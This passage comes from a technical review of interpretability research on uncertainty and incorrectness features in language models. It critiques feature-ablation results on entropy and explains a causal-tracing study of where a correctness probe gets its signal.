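Patel and colleagues describe uncertainty features as essential, incorrectness features as inert and confounded features as harmful. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion, because they screened the confounded features before the final test. Using a separate half of the questions, they kept only features whose removal reduced entropy without lowering accuracy. When they screened for lower entropy alone, switching off the resulting 86 features lowered Llama's accuracy by 10.78 points. Even uncertainty features could be switched off together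 with little change in accuracy if they had passed the full screening.

The incorrectness category is also fragile. When Patel and colleagues divided answers at the median entropy instead of dropping the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in the category. Most moved to the confounded category, so the original test may have missed their link to uncertainty. Patel and colleagues also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, which makes some false positives likely. Switching off features so weakly linked to errors might have no effect, even if other features do cause errors.

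Switching off the 55 confounded features cut Llama's mean entropy by 75%, from 0.824 to 0.205, but the share of wrong answers fell only from 38.1% to 37.0%. With a mean of 0.205, at most a quarter of the answers can have an entropy above 0.824. Since 37% are wrong, at least 12% of all answers must be wrong and have an entropy below 0.824. A detector that flagged only answers above 0.824 would therefore miss at least about a third of the errors.

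Entropy can still help predict errors in an unedited model. In the original Llama, it predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.805, slightly better than the 0.787 from three confounded features in layer 18. But this depends on a correlation between entropy and correctness that an edit or further training can weaken, as with the entropy neurons described earlier. Patel and colleagues don't report the AUROC of entropy after the edit, so the edit may have preserved the ranking of answers by entropy, even though a fixed threshold would need adjusting.

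### Where a correctness probe gets its signal

A probe could predict errors from the same computation that produces the answer, or from a separate assessment of how hard the question is. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SCIURus*, tried to distinguish these possibilities in eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe used the last layer's hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered.

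They first used causal tracing, a kind of patching, which takes three runs:

1. They ran the model on the question and saved its internal states.
2. They ran it again with the vectors for the question's subject set to zero, which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. They repeated the damaged run but restored one saved state, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer and the probe's score recovered.

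If the answer and the probe depend on the same parts of the model, both should recover by the same proportion. With m for the probability of the correct answer's first token and p for the probe's score, the prediction is

(m_restored − m_damaged) / (m_normal − m_damaged) = (p_restored − p_damaged) / (p_normal − p_damaged)

For example, suppose the damage lowers m from 0.9 to 0.1 and p from 0.7 to 0.2. If restoring one state raises m to 0.5, halfway back to normal, p should rise to 0.45.

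The prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in m in most cases, and it fitted significantly better than chance in 403 of 414 tests on individual questions. The most important states for the answer and for the probe were in similar places, at the subject's tokens in earlier layers and at the last token in later layers. There were exceptions, such as the question of who owns Google Street View, where restoring the token "Google" made the correct answer less likely but raised the probe's score.

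Teplica and colleagues also removed whole attention and MLP blocks one at a time. The change in the probe's score predicted the change in accuracy significantly better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. Most of these datasets test factual recall, but a smaller experiment on simple arithmetic gave the same result in 11 of 12 cases. In the median combination, however, the prediction explained only a third of the variation in accuracy.

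The probe's signal therefore seems to come largely from the parts of the model that produce the answer. But removing an early or late block can damage a model's ability to write coherent text, which would lower accuracy and could disrupt the probe even if the probe and the answer depended on different information. A block also contributes to thousands of features, so separate features for uncertainty and incorrectness could depend on the same block.

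Causal tracing also left out the errors that are hardest to detect, because Teplica and colleagues excluded questions on which the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. One of these was about the instrument that Terence Blanchard plays, which the model answered confidently but incorrectly. They suggest that in some of these cases the probe tracks the computation behind the wrong answer. The probe's score would then be high because the model recalled its wrong answer strongly. This could help explain why Cheang and colleagues' probes had trouble detecting errors from learned associations.
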